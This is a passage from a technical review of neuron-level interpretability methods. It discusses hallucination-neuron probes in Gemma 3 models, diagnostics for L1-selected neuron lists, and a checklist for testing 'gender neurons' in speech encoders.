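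McGrath and colleagues and Patrawala and colleagues both studied whole layers of text models, so their figures may not apply to a few hundred neurons in a speech encoder. Patrawala and colleagues found no such reversal in GPT-2 or Phi models, and they caution that removing a whole layer's contribution puts a model in an unnatural state. Still, the possibility that later layers compensate matters when researchers compare layers. If zeroing gender neurons in layer 2 does less damage than zeroing them in layer 11, one reason may be that layer 2 has ten later layers to compensate for the loss.

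Compensation mainly weakens negative results, such as a conclusion that a layer or list of neurons has no role. It cannot easily explain a large, selective drop like the one Lin and colleagues found for gender.

### Effective neurons need not be the only ones

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, tested whether an effective set of neurons was the only one. Gao and colleagues had reported in 2025 that a few feedforward neurons both predict and influence hallucination, which is when a language model gives false or unsupported answers. Cavus and colleagues repeated the search in two Gemma 3 models, using three collections of factual questions.

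They asked each question ten times and kept only questions that the model always got right or always got wrong. They then trained a probe on all 348,160 neurons with an L1 penalty, which grows with the total size of the probe's weights and drives most of them to zero. Between two and nine neurons kept a nonzero weight. On biomedical questions, these neurons separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.97 in Gemma 3 4B. AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

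Different lists of neurons can predict equally well, because an L1 penalty makes the choice between similar neurons almost arbitrary. If two neurons always have the same activation, a probe can give the first a weight of 1 and the second 0, or the reverse, or give each 0.5. All three versions make identical predictions and have an L1 penalty of 1, so tiny differences in the data determine which neuron gets on the list. An L2 penalty adds up the squared weights instead, which gives 1 for the first two versions and 0.5 for the third, so it favors splitting the weight between the neurons.

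Cavus and colleagues proposed five diagnostics for such lists. They describe the thresholds as rough guidelines.

| Diagnostic | Warning sign | Result in Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with neurons outside the list | More than about 30% of the list has a correlation above 0.7 with an unselected neuron | 19 of 22 neurons |
| Overlap between lists from resampled training data | Average below 0.7 | 0.45 to 0.69 |
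| Share of the list that an L2 probe also ranks at the top | Below 50% | 0 to 25% |
| Ablation compared with random neurons from the same layers | No larger effect than random neurons | Accuracy 47.2% with the listed neurons zeroed and 48.2% with random ones, from 49.6% |
| Overlap between lists from different datasets or models | Near zero | 0 to 0.29 between datasets |

The first three diagnostics gave warnings on every dataset, so each list seems to be a sample from larger groups of similar neurons. The transfer tests support this. The lists for biomedical questions and web questions had no neurons in common, but a probe trained on the web questions still ranked answers to the biomedical ones with an AUROC of 0.81.

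The ablation results are weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Zeroing the listed neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 points in Gemma 3 4B and by 0.9 points in MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the model. Both drops were statistically significant, but the test compared them with the unmodified model, not with zeroing random neurons. In Gemma 3 4B, zeroing random neurons lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, so only about one point of the drop was specific to the listed neurons. In MedGemma 4B, zeroing random neurons raised accuracy.

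Doubling the neurons' activity also lowered accuracy in both models. If the neurons simply controlled hallucination, reducing and increasing their activity should have opposite effects, whereas a general disturbance could lower accuracy in both cases. The selected neurons may include some that predict correct answers and some that predict wrong ones, which would make the result harder to interpret. Cavus and colleagues did not test whether the intervention damaged other abilities, and they call this the most important next step.

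A set of neurons is effective if removing it changes the property more than suitable controls do. It is also unique if no other set of similar size would do the same. Yavuz's patching experiment shows that an effective set can contain neurons that substitute for one another, while in the Gemma models the likely substitutes are outside the list. Finding an effective set is enough to change a model's behaviour, provided removing it does little other damage, but not to show that the property lies in those neurons.

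Some of the five diagnostics need adapting for speech. Activation counts are computed for each neuron separately, and neurons are compared only in the ranking, so two neurons with the same activation pattern usually both get on the list and the L1 problem does not arise. But a neuron just below a threshold can still be a good substitute for one just above it, so researchers could also ablate unselected neurons that correlate strongly with the gender neurons.

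### A checklist for gender neurons

A list of gender neurons also has to be separated from a list of pitch neurons. Namazifard and Galke (2025) faced the same problem with culture and language in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*. They used the entropy method to select neurons for each language and each culture, then removed the language neurons from the culture lists. On average, 56.7 percent of the culture neurons remained. They then zeroed each group separately and compared the effects with those of zeroing random sets of the same size.

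Lin and colleagues already have lists of pitch neurons and gender neurons, so they could easily remove the pitch neurons from the gender list. But a neuron that fell just short of the cutoff for the pitch list would remain, and it could still track pitch. Comparing men and women within a shared pitch range, as suggested earlier, would identify such neurons.

The checklist below applies these tests to gender neurons in a speech model. The last column covers the speech and audio studies from earlier sections.

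| Check | What to do for gender neurons | What speech studies have done |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups | Ablate the male and female lists in turn, and measure the effect on men and women each time | **Done** for gender by Lin and colleagues and, with one list per emotion, by Zhao, Schuller and Sisman |
| Matched random neurons | Use many random sets with the same number of neurons per layer and similar activation levels | **Partly done.** The MelHuBERT gender erasure had no random control. The emotion study used five random sets without matching layers, after a pilot check found similar results with matching. The study of cognitive impairment matched layers and activation levels |
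| Made-up groups | Divide the speakers at random into two groups, select neurons for each and ablate them | **Not reported** |
| Replacement values | Use averages, values from the same gender and values from the other gender as well as zero | **Not reported** for gender. Nakai and colleagues used median values to steer the output language |
| Other tasks | Test phone recognition and other abilities after the ablation | **Partly done.** Lin, Yang and colleagues tested other tasks in audio-language models, but nobody reports this for the MelHuBERT gender erasure |
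| Correlated properties | Remove pitch neurons from the list, and compare men and women with similar pitch | **Partly done.** Lin and colleagues counted the neurons on both lists but did not ablate the two groups separately |
| Stability | Select neurons again from other speakers and another dataset, and measure the overlap | **Partly done.** *What Do Neurons Listen To?* found matching gender neurons in two collections, and the emotion study tested transfer between datasets |
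| Substitutes | Ablate random halves of the list and correlated neurons outside it, then train a new classifier on what remains | **Not reported** for gender neurons |
| Compensation | Repeat the ablation with the later layers held at their original outputs | **Not reported** |
| Sufficiency | Remove all other neurons except the general-purpose ones, without retraining | **Partly done.** Lin and colleagues and Lin, Cheng and colleagues pruned the other neurons, but retraining may explain some of the results |

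Testing other replacement values would be especially informative for the gender erasure, and it requires no further training. Researchers could replace the female neurons' activations in a woman's recording with values from other women saying the same sounds, and then with values from men. If neither replacement raises the error rate, zeroing probably raised it by removing an offset. If only the men's values raise it, the neurons carry information that differs between men and women and that the model uses. If other women's values raise it as much as men's, the neurons probably carry details of individual voices, and "gender neurons" would be the wrong name for them.
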